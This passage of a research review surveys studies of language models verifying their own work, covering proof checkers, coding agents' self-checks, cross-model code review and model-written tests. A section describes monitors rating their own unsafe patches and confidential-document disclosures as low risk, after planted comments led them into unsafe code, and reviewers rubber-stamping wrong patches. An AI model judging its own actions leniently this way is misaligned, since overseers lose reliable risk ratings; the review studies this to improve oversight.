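Chen and colleagues then asked the models to judge another model's solutions. Training on checking raised the accuracy of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, from 46% to 62%, while training on solving had almost no effect. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 64% to 70% with training on checking, and almost as much, to 69%, with training on solving. Training on checking also made the models about as good at solving problems as training on solving did, and their reasoning was shorter.

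All those labels come from an answer key, which a mathematical proof doesn't have. A proof may contain a bad step and still reach a true conclusion. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to check proofs. Mathematicians first scored a sample of AI-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). DeepSeek then trained a verifier model to write a critique of each proof and predict its score, giving it more reward the closer its prediction was to the mathematicians' score.

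A verifier could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws, so the mathematicians scored critiques as well. DeepSeek trained a second checker on those scores to judge whether the flaws in a critique were real. The verifier's reward then depended on both its score and its critique.

DeepSeek then trained a generator to write proofs. When the generator was asked to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. DeepSeek changed the reward so that 76% of it depended on the verifier's score for the proof and 24% on the generator's assessment of its own work. The second part was the quality of the self-critique multiplied by the accuracy of the self-assigned score.

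When the verifier scores a proof 0, the generator gets no reward if it rates the proof as perfect, but 0.24 if it identifies the failure and explains it properly. A sound proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The reward is therefore higher for reporting an error than for hiding it, and highest for fixing it.

In the contest tests, a single model wrote the proofs and checked each one 64 times. Mathematicians then marked the best proof for each problem. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition. Its proofs for the solved problems passed all 64 checks, and for the others it usually found real faults in its own proof. The sample is small, at 24 problems from three contests, but the marking was done by people rather than DeepSeek's own verifier.

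The training therefore works on at least one kind of task that has no final answer to check against. It still needs a standard that experts can apply consistently, and it started from their scores. In the last two rounds, an automated process replaced the human scoring, and DeepSeek reports that its labels agreed well with expert judgment. If the verifier misses a flaw, the generator gets full reward for missing it too, so the method can train a shared error into the model. Before a model could be trained this way to check its own discharge summaries, doctors would have to agree on which omissions matter and score many examples.

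### Newer models and harder tasks

Coding agents can check their work by running it as well as rereading it. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. They identified when each agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that solution in a clean environment and ran the benchmark's official tests on it. They could then compare the test results with those of the agent's own checks.

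| Model | First solutions that were right | Wrong solutions the check exposed | Solutions passing the check that were right | Exposed errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 52% | 49% |

Agents checked their work more than 99% of the time, and the errors their checks reported were usually real. But the checks missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions on average, and half of GPT-5.5's. These miss rates may be underestimates, because the models that labelled the recordings counted an error as exposed if a command's output contradicted the task, even if the agent didn't notice at first.

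The stronger models' checks exposed a smaller share of their errors, probably because stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to see. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Li, in which weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones. In Luo and colleagues' data, however, the stronger models were so much better at repair that they still fixed a larger share of their errors. GPT-5.5 found and repaired about 37% of its wrong first solutions, and Qwen3.5-9B about 16%.

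A model's work can pass its own checks and still be wrong if those checks are weak. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 engineering simulation programs that AI agents finished and submitted but that failed independent tests. One program passed the agent's own tests but failed all six independent ones. *CLI-Universe* (2026) attributes 47% to 60% of the failures of four leading models to faults in checking, a category that includes stopping too early. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly ran checks that were too weak, while GPT-5.3-Codex tended to skip checking. This skipping differs from the near-universal checking that Luo and colleagues found, perhaps because the models, the software around them and the definition of a check were all different.

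GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are the strongest models in these experiments, and their developers have since released better ones. Most of the other results come from much smaller models. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, Buvanesh and colleagues give only the gap between the success rate on a single attempt and the rate of succeeding at least once in five. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the gap is 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. A model could gain that much by always recognising its best attempt, but the figures don't measure how well either model would recognise it.

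The need for an answer key is a harder limitation to remove, because testing newer models doesn't eliminate it. Benchmark designers choose questions they can mark, and many of those have a single right answer or a test that a program can run. These are often the easiest questions for a model to check too, so the results may overstate how well self-checking works on open-ended tasks. Stav and colleagues, for instance, left out summarising and other long-form writing, where people disagree about what counts as an error.

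## Experiments that change only the apparent author

A benchmark can count the errors that a model approves in its own work, but we can't tell from the count alone whether the model was lenient or made the same mistake when grading as when writing. To separate the two, researchers keep the work fixed and change only who seems to have written it. Any change in the verdict must then come from how the work was presented.

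### One patch in three places

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers that label each part as the user's or the model's. Software can put any text under either marker. Khullar and colleagues used this to compare a model's ratings of the same code patch when it gave the rating in the reply that contained the patch, in a later turn, and in a fresh context where the user's message presented the patch as a proposal with no stated author.

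The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For correctness, they used SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests that show whether a patch works. For security, they planted comments in the code, supposedly from a maintainer, that asked for unsafe practices such as database queries that an attacker could exploit. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed those comments, and asked the models how risky each patch was and whether to approve it. Other tasks involved actions on a computer, such as dealing with phishing emails.

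In a fresh context, the correctness ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same reply. The ratings would put about 1 in 100 random pairs of one working and one failing patch in the wrong order in a fresh context, 8 in a later turn and 11 in the same reply. The ratings got worse because the bias raised the scores of failing patches more than those of working ones.

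An AUROC of 0.99 is suspiciously good, because Luo and colleagues found that agents' own checks missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions. Khullar and colleagues also don't make clear whether the figures belong to GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. When they posted a summary online, one reader noticed that most models seemed to score GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, and wondered how informative the ratings were. The drop between placements is probably more trustworthy than the starting level.

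In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when it appeared to be their own work. In a simulated company mailbox, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when it appeared to have just sent the document itself. Such extreme reversals were uncommon, but they happened five to ten times as often as reversals in the opposite direction. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reported that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

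Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the security of its code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

### Telling the model who wrote the work

Khullar and colleagues also tested the effect of naming the author. In a fresh context, they told a model that it had written an unsafe patch, told it that another model had, or gave no author. A model's average risk ratings in the three cases usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Moving the patch into the model's own turn lowered the rating by much more than that.

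Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) attribute more influence to labels in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. Judges then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The researchers labelled each selection, sometimes falsely, as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, regardless of which model had made the selection. All ten judges showed this effect, but Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered them for work labelled as another model's.

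The two studies disagree less than they seem. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is 5% of a ten-point one. Labels apparently have a small effect, and in code review it is much weaker than the effect of placement. Story ingredients also have no right answer, so a judge has little besides the label to go on. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points out of 10 and slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

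### Why ordinary testing can miss the bias

Developers often test a monitor, the model that watches for bad actions, on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. Khullar and colleagues found that this can hide a monitor's worse performance on its own work. When the patches came from another model, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-reply and later-turn formats, so a developer would conclude that asking for a rating in the same conversation did no harm. Once deployed, the monitor would rate its own patches, and the AUROC would be 0.89 or 0.92.

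The developer would probably use the same test to set the approval threshold. Suppose almost no failing patch by another author scores above 7, so the developer approves any patch that does. If the model then gives its own failing patches an extra point or two, some of them will be approved, and the developer could not have predicted this from the test results.

To test whether authorship caused the effect, the researchers had models rate each other's work as well as their own. In the coding tasks, the increase in a patch's rating when it appeared in the model's own turn was largest if that model had actually written the patch, and often disappeared if another model had. But in 200 prewritten computer-use scenarios, models still rated actions as less risky when the actions appeared to be theirs.

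Khullar and colleagues report in their summary that a model shows minimal extra leniency towards its own patches in a fresh context. A fresh context therefore seems to remove most of this bias, although a model can still accept errors that it shares with the generator.

### The self-correction blind spot

Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating, whereas Tsui tested whether a model corrects an error without being asked. Tsui placed the same wrong statement either in the model's own reply or in the user's message, then let the model continue. In one example, the model ended its turn after its own reply gave 1 + 1 as 3, but when the user made the same mistake, the model corrected it and briefly explained addition.

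Tsui measures the gap by comparing how often the model still reaches the right final answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

On the simplest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of errors when they appeared in the user's message, but only 42.7% when they appeared in its own reply, a blind spot of 57%. Across both simple and harder tasks, the average blind spot for 14 open-weight models without special training in long reasoning was 64.5%. Missing knowledge can't explain that gap, since the models corrected the same errors when they appeared in a user's message.

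Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced it by 76.0%. The blind spot was small or absent in models already trained to reason at length. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five widely used sets of training conversations, the median response contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that tend to introduce a correction. In two sets written by reasoning models, the median response contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other.

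The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, many of them easy to spot. Tsui also took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors as if a user had made them. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. They may have had the knowledge to catch more of their errors than that, but the result suggests that changing the apparent author doesn't get models to correct most of the errors they make themselves, at least for models of this size.

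In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) studied models that had been told to audit their reasoning. They took a wrong claim from the model's reasoning and repeated it as a user's message, a tool's output or a note in the system's memory. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, at least one of these changes significantly increased how often the model named the error and rejected it. For Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic, the rate rose from 17% to 70% when the claim appeared as a memory note. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning added only about 7 percentage points, so drawing attention to the claim was not enough to produce the larger increase.

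Urging the model to doubt itself did not work either. When the prompt warned that previous thoughts might contain errors, the rate fell to 3%. The best of three such prompts reached 23%.

However, moving the claim had little effect on the final answers. The models often recalculated the right result without mentioning that an earlier step was wrong. That may be harmless in arithmetic, but anyone who had already acted on the earlier step would get no warning. The experiment used only 30 problems per combination and older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

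Chen and colleagues also dispute the importance of "Wait", because models usually corrected claims in a user's message at least as often without the word as with it. But Tsui had put "Wait" in the model's own reply. The newer experiment shows that the word is unnecessary when the claim is in the user's message. How much it helps when the claim is in the model's reply remains an open question.

### Preferring one's own text

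Self-attribution bias is easy to confuse with self-preference, which appears when a model compares different texts. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng distinguished self-preference from self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own outputs from those of other models and people. They used "self" to mean only the same underlying model, and did not claim that a model has any idea of itself. Of the three models they tested on summaries, GPT-4 was the best at recognising its own, and all three showed the strongest self-preference when comparing their summaries with ones written by people. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) proposed that familiarity causes self-preference. They found that models gave higher marks than people did to text that was predictable to the models, as their own text tends to be.

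*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of the self-preference in capable models was justified because their answers were better. But when stronger models did produce a worse answer, they were more biased towards it than weaker models were. When models reasoned at length before giving a verdict, they showed less of this unjustified preference.

Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's and found that measured favouritism depended heavily on this control. On a set of mathematics problems, it fell from 29.4% to 4.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, too low to distinguish from chance. For Qwen 2.5 7B it fell from 46.6% to 18.9%, still clearly above zero.

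Newer models show the preference too. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. To allow for quality, they compared the rank that a model gave its own answer with the average rank that the other seven models gave the same answer:

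rank bias = average rank from the other models − rank from the model that wrote it

On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 positions. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but its bias was only 0.97 positions because the other models ranked its answers nearly as high. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the average bias on a subset of questions, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions, so the models did not need a label to favour their own work.

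These numbers don't establish who was right. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, and a model that favours answers citing guidelines will both write such answers and rank them highly. Chae and colleagues found no such preference when the judges didn't know who had chosen the story ingredients. Their estimate accounted for selection quality and judge strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. Every selection drew on the same prewritten sentences, so the judges had no writing style to recognise. The result fits the idea that self-preference depends on how a text is written, though ranking medical answers and scoring story ingredients differ in many other ways.

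Differences in quality can't explain self-attribution bias, because the patches being compared are identical. Khullar and colleagues also found that a model's ratings separated working patches from failing ones less accurately in the original conversation. Greater knowledge of the patch is therefore unlikely to explain the higher ratings there, because it should have made them more accurate.

### What might cause the leniency

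One possible cause is commitment, the tendency to stand by an answer already given. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked the model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it reconsider, in most cases after advice from a fictitious second model. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% when it couldn't. When the researchers replaced its right answers to trivially easy questions about even numbers with wrong ones, it changed 74.5% of the wrong answers, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it saw.

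Even a single word in a model's previous turn can shift its answer to a different question. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) describes testing this by placing either "Yes" or "No" in that turn. Removing one pattern from the model's activations eliminated at least 83% of the shift in every model tested.

The coding results make most sense if the bias appears only when text the model would have written is in the place where its own text normally goes. Commitment alone can't explain them, because models often graded another model's patch no more leniently when it appeared in their own turn. Recognition of familiar text alone can't either, because Khullar and colleagues saw little sign that models favour their own patches in a fresh context. A reader of the online summary raised the possibility that the steps leading up to the patch matter more than the patch itself, and the experiments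 don't settle this.

Training on conversations seems a better explanation for the blind spot. Models see many examples of responding to a user and few of objecting to their own words. Most of the planted errors weren't the models' own, so the blind spot doesn't depend on a model recognizing its own work. Tsui measured the average difference in activations between an error in the model's turn and the same error in the user's turn, then subtracted that difference while the model was processing an error in its own turn. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 2% to 26%, compared with 65% when the error was in the user's message. A random change of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that the conversational role matters in small models. However, "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it must work mainly in another way.

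Models trained to reason at length largely avoid the blind spot, but Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias in them, which suggests that the two problems are partly separate. Learning to backtrack while solving a problem may not teach a model to judge its finished work more strictly.

### Models and settings not yet tested

The newest models that Khullar and colleagues tested were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the placement test on later models. The label experiment included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the medical ranking experiment included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but neither experiment presented the same work both in the model's own turn and in a fresh context. There isn't even this indirect evidence for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

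The tasks were also short. In practice, a coding agent may work through hundreds of steps, and its software may replace the early part of the conversation with a summary to save space. Khullar and colleagues did not test the bias under these conditions. The summary might weaken the bias by removing the model's own wording, or it might keep the claim that the work is sound and drop the evidence against it.

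## Experiments that change the reviewer of AI-written code

Reviewing in a fresh context removes most of a model's leniency towards its own patches, but not the errors that come from its training. Some teams therefore ask another company's model to review the code. Experiments on this practice in 2026 gave conflicting results about how much it helps. In one, the effect depended almost entirely on which model reviewed the code. In another, the main benefit came from combining two models' reviews.

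### Two models review each other's programs

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write programs for 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests. Each model then reviewed both sets of drafts. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run any code, and it had to submit either the original draft or a corrected version as the final program.

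| Author | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

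A review that turns a failing draft into a passing program is a fix, and one that turns a passing draft into a failing program is a regression. Only 10 of Claude's drafts were wrong, so reviewers had few chances to make fixes and many to cause regressions. Claude and GPT-5.5 each fixed 3 of the 10. GPT-5.5 did worse only because it broke 13 working programs, while Claude broke 3. In one of those 13, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding a running median with a new one that failed the hidden tests.

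The number of programs that passed after review depended much more on the reviewer than on the author. After Claude's review, 104 of GPT-5.5's programs and 106 of Claude's passed. After GPT-5.5's review, 98 of GPT-5.5's programs and 96 of Claude's passed. Each reviewer seems to have largely worked through each problem again and succeeded about as often whoever had written the draft.

The experiment includes all four pairings of writer and reviewer, so we can separate the reviewer's ability from the effect of using a different model. Claude's reviews led to a pass rate 6.9 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's, averaged over the two models that wrote the code. Cross-model review led to a pass rate 1.7 points lower than self-review, averaged over both reviewers, but that is a difference of four programs in 232 and could easily be chance.

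In *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, Caridad (2026) compared GPT-5.5 and Claude as reviewers on 1,000 real pull requests. GPT-5.5 caught 62.0% of the serious bugs in Claude's code, compared with 60.0% for Claude itself. In code from OpenAI's agent Codex, Claude caught 53.7% and GPT-5.5 caught 50.5%. Averaged across the two sets of code, cross-model review caught 2.6 percentage points more of the serious bugs than self-review. Caridad works for Greptile, a code-review company that now sells a feature based on this result.

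Xiang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 tends to rewrite a program from scratch where Claude makes small repairs. But they didn't count rewrites, and the small repair they cite as typical of Claude appears in their table of cases as GPT-5.5's repair of its own draft. Some of the fixes may also have little to do with finding bugs. In one, Claude only removed stray formatting that had stopped the evaluation software from reading the program.

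The instructions probably encouraged regressions, because the reviewer always had to produce a program but didn't have to decide first whether the draft needed changing. A verifier that only accepts or rejects can't break working code directly, but its false rejections cause the same harm later if the generator responds by rewriting correct code.

### Combining two reviews

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how many errors reviewers found rather than how many programs they repaired. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The same model then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Reviewers listed the errors they could find, and software matched their lists against the planted errors.

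Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines recall (the share of planted errors found) with precision (the share of reported errors that match a planted one). Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh context and 27.1% in the conversation that had produced the text, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The reviewer in the fresh context also didn't see the original request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fresh context.

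A fresh context clearly helped in the placement experiment by Khullar and colleagues, but the reviewer there was asked to rate one patch, and leniency can directly raise a rating. Song's reviewers had to find the errors themselves, and removing leniency doesn't help a reviewer notice an error.

The comparison also depends on which data Song kept. Song excluded one of the three self-review runs because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files, so Song could not confirm that a model had produced them. Song also dropped 14 cross-model sessions that had failed. With all the data, self-review scores 24.5% instead of 27.1%, though the difference from the fresh context still isn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The remaining same-model records lack raw model output, so nobody can check those either.

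Combining reviews gave a clearer result. One fresh-context review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-context reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 6.7 to 22.0 percentage points. Claude's reviews varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors in three runs, and the comparison above uses some of the best runs. But even the worst mixed pair, at 44.7%, found more errors than the best pair of Claude reviews.

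GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Song compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4 on the 29 texts that had complete data. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a more capable one. Song also reanalysed published data from another benchmark, where a mixed pair caught 0.5 percentage points more of the wrong responses than two reviews by the same model, which could also be due to chance.

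Of the 150 errors, 65 were missed by both Claude and GPT-5.4. If their misses had been independent, that number would have been about 54. By the formula given earlier, the correlation between their misses is about 0.31. GPT-5.4 therefore added a good deal to Claude's review, but less than an independent reviewer with the same hit rate would have.

A second reviewer also raises false alarms of its own. In most conditions, around seven in ten reported errors were not among the planted ones, although some may have been real defects. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from cross-model reviews to the reviewer's own assumptions. In most of those, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature mentioned in the text did not exist, possibly because its training data didn't cover it.

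### How often different models make the same mistake

Much larger datasets show how similar models' errors are, though not in code review. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

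Suppose a verifier answers each question itself and approves the generator's answer if the two match. The generator has made 100 errors, and the verifier also gets half of those questions wrong. If the two models choose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the verifier approves 30 of the errors. If they matched only by chance, 33% of the time, it would approve about 17.

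Models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or base architecture, or were similar in size. After allowing for these factors, more accurate models still agreed more often when both were wrong. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that their errors are independent.

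Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the agreement. If the key marks a correct option as wrong, two good models that both choose it will appear to share an error. The effect would be largest for the most accurate models, because they make fewer real errors.

Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family and from different families, using 15 open-weight models that judged fixed claims. They trained probes to read each model's verdict from its activations. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% and 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

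Correlation accounts for only about half of the joint errors. Gorbett and colleagues estimate the drop at about one percentage point, though individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A team choosing between two verifiers would usually gain more by picking the one that makes fewer errors than by picking the one from another model family.

Errors overlap in whole programs too. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write programs for three old contest problems, then paired the programs and counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed on the same input. Pairing improved reliability by an amount that depended on the problem, the programming language and the generation settings, but the programs' failures were not independent. This fits Ron and colleagues' results with coding agents.

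### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

A test can reveal an error only if its expected result is correct. Suppose a shop wants to give a discount on orders of 100 items or more, but a model writes code that gives the discount only on orders above 100. If the model also writes a test that specifies no discount for exactly 100 items, the incorrect code will pass.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how often tests miss such mistakes. They had five models write programs for tasks from three benchmarks and kept only the programs that ran but gave wrong output, excluding any that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests. From the rest, they chose the hardest fault for each task. The model that wrote each chosen program then wrote tests for it. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program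 and passed on a correct one.

The models detected about 25% of the faults when they wrote tests from the task description alone, in a fresh context, and about 14% when they wrote them in the conversation that had produced the faulty program.

Seeing the faulty code seems to lower detection, rather than the conversation around it. In a fresh context with both the description and the code, detection was on average 13.2 points lower than with the description alone, a loss at least as large as the 11.7 points from continuing the conversation. Writing tests in a fresh context is therefore not enough if that context still includes the code. When models could see the code, also giving them the task description improved detection by only 1.9 points.

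Tests written from the description alone often exercised the faulty behaviour less than tests written by models that saw the code, yet they caught more faults. This suggests that the models that saw the code tended to test the right cases but expect the wrong results. More elaborate prompts didn't help. When the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 question and revise its tests, it wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 but still detected fewer faults than it had from the description alone. The tests ran more than 90% of the program's lines in all but one combination of model and method, so line coverage, a common measure of test quality, would not have revealed the problem.

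Even without seeing the code, the models missed about three quarters of the faults. In some cases they may have misread the task the same way twice. In others they may have understood it but not thought of the input that exposes the fault, especially since the experiment favoured faults that are hard to expose. A different model's tests might help distinguish these explanations, but Konstantinou and colleagues had each model test only its own programs.

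Models also copy other authors' bugs. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) gave 11 models 318 Java methods with real bugs from open-source projects, then ran each test the models generated on both the buggy and repaired methods.

| What the model saw | Tests that demanded the bug | Tests that caught the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
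| Repaired code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| A description that the model wrote from the buggy code | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Buggy code and that description | 3.80% | 3.17% |

A test "demanded the bug" if it passed on the buggy method and failed on the repaired one. For example, one method should treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters, but the buggy version treated them as different when Java stored them in different formats. A model that saw this version wrote a test requiring the wrong answer. Models that wrote more bug-catching tests from repaired code also tended to write more bug-demanding tests from buggy code. These models may have been better at working out what the code did, whether or not the code was right.

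Unlike the repaired code, the description is available in practice. Giving models the description instead of the buggy code raised the average number of methods where a model caught the bug from 45 to 73 of 318. Adding the description alongside the code made little difference. The improvement is still modest, perhaps because a description derived from buggy code can carry the bug over.

In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), model-written tests caught at most about 30% of faults in model-written code, even when the models received explicit specifications and inputs known to trigger the faults. When models judged their own test cases in *Coding Triangle* (2025), most of their mistakes were approvals of wrong ones.

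### Reviewers that can run the code

Some reviewers can write and run tests while they review. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models this ability, but no internet access, and asked them to accept or reject 90 patches for Django, a Python web framework. Various AI agents had written the patches, and all 90 had passed their benchmark's tests. The researchers judged 55 wrong and 35 right, using stricter tests and their own inspection. They also varied the effort setting, which controls how much work the model does before it answers.

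| Reviewer | False acceptance, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | False rejection, all efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 6–9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 6–20% |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Being able to run tests helps less here than it might elsewhere, because every patch had already passed the obvious tests and the reviewer had to think of a case those tests had missed. If one in six incoming patches were wrong, Opus at high effort would raise the share of correct patches from 83% before review to 91% among those it accepted.

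At low effort, Opus gave 18 of its 90 verdicts without any hidden reasoning. It approved all 18 patches, 6 of which were wrong. This looks like rubber-stamping, though the other 12 patches were right.

The false acceptance rates may be overestimates, because the stricter tests sometimes check behaviour that the original bug report did not require. A model compared the tests with the reports and classified the tested behaviour as clearly required for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, and as not required for 32. The reviewers did better on the patches where the report required the behaviour. Without the 32 doubtful patches, the advantage of high effort over low effort was no longer statistically significant for any of the three models. Shen works for Trust My Bot, whose software puts code changes through this kind of review, so the unflattering results do not promote the company's product.

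Knowing the official repair did not make Opus a stricter reviewer. When asked to write the official repair from the bug report alone, Opus reproduced 67% of the changed lines that weren't in the report, so it had probably seen many of the repairs in training. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches in reviews that appeared to rely on this memory and 46% in the others. The difference might arise because the patches in the memory-based reviews were harder, and Opus itself judged which reviews relied on memory.

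### Ability, difference and execution

The reviewer's ability explains most of the results of Xiang and colleagues' experiment, and could explain much of the benefit that Song found. Earlier research by Olausson and others, cited by Xiang and colleagues, found the largest gains when a stronger model repaired a weaker one's code. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of Song's outside reviewers, scored 24.0%, or 27.0% without the original request, while Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh context. Gemini's findings also overlapped least with Claude's. The reviewer that differed most from the author was therefore the least useful, though any reviewer that finds few errors will overlap little with others.

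Differences between models matter more when a team combines reviews than when it chooses one, because a second run of the same model tends to find many of the same errors. On average, two of Claude's fresh-context reviews shared 52% of their combined findings, compared with 46% for a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review. For a single reviewer, the evidence suggests that switching models adds a few points at most, and a large gap in ability can easily outweigh that gain.

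The kind of work may matter too. In Song's experiment, Claude in a fresh context scored 40.7% on code, higher than any outside reviewer, including GPT-5.4 at 37.2%. GPT-5.4 did much better on the tutorials, scoring 42.1% to Claude's 24.5%. Song did not test these differences for significance.

The experiments disagree partly because they measure different things. Xiang and colleagues count working programs, so a reviewer loses credit whenever it breaks one. The 56.7% in Song's comparison is only the share of planted errors that the reviewers found, so a reviewer that objected to every line could score close to 100%. The same second model can therefore look helpful by one measure and harmful by the other.

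The ability to run code can't explain why Xiang and colleagues' results differ from Song's, since reviewers didn't run tests in either experiment. Running tests might have changed the size of the effects, though. If GPT-5.5 had run both Claude's draft and its own rewrite on the same inputs, it could have noticed some of the 13 programs it broke. But Shen and colleagues gave every reviewer the same tools, so their results don't show how much those tools helped. Song proposes a study that varies the author, the reviewer and the context separately. To measure how much running code helps, that study would also need reviewers of similar ability, each working both with and without the ability to run code.

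## Checks on medical images and clinical text, by models and by clinicians

A verifier can't run an answer about a chest X-ray or a letter to a patient as it could run code, so it has to look at the image again, compare the text with the patient's record, or hand the work to a clinician. Researchers have tested all three methods, though often with small or older models.

### Models that judge their own reading of an image

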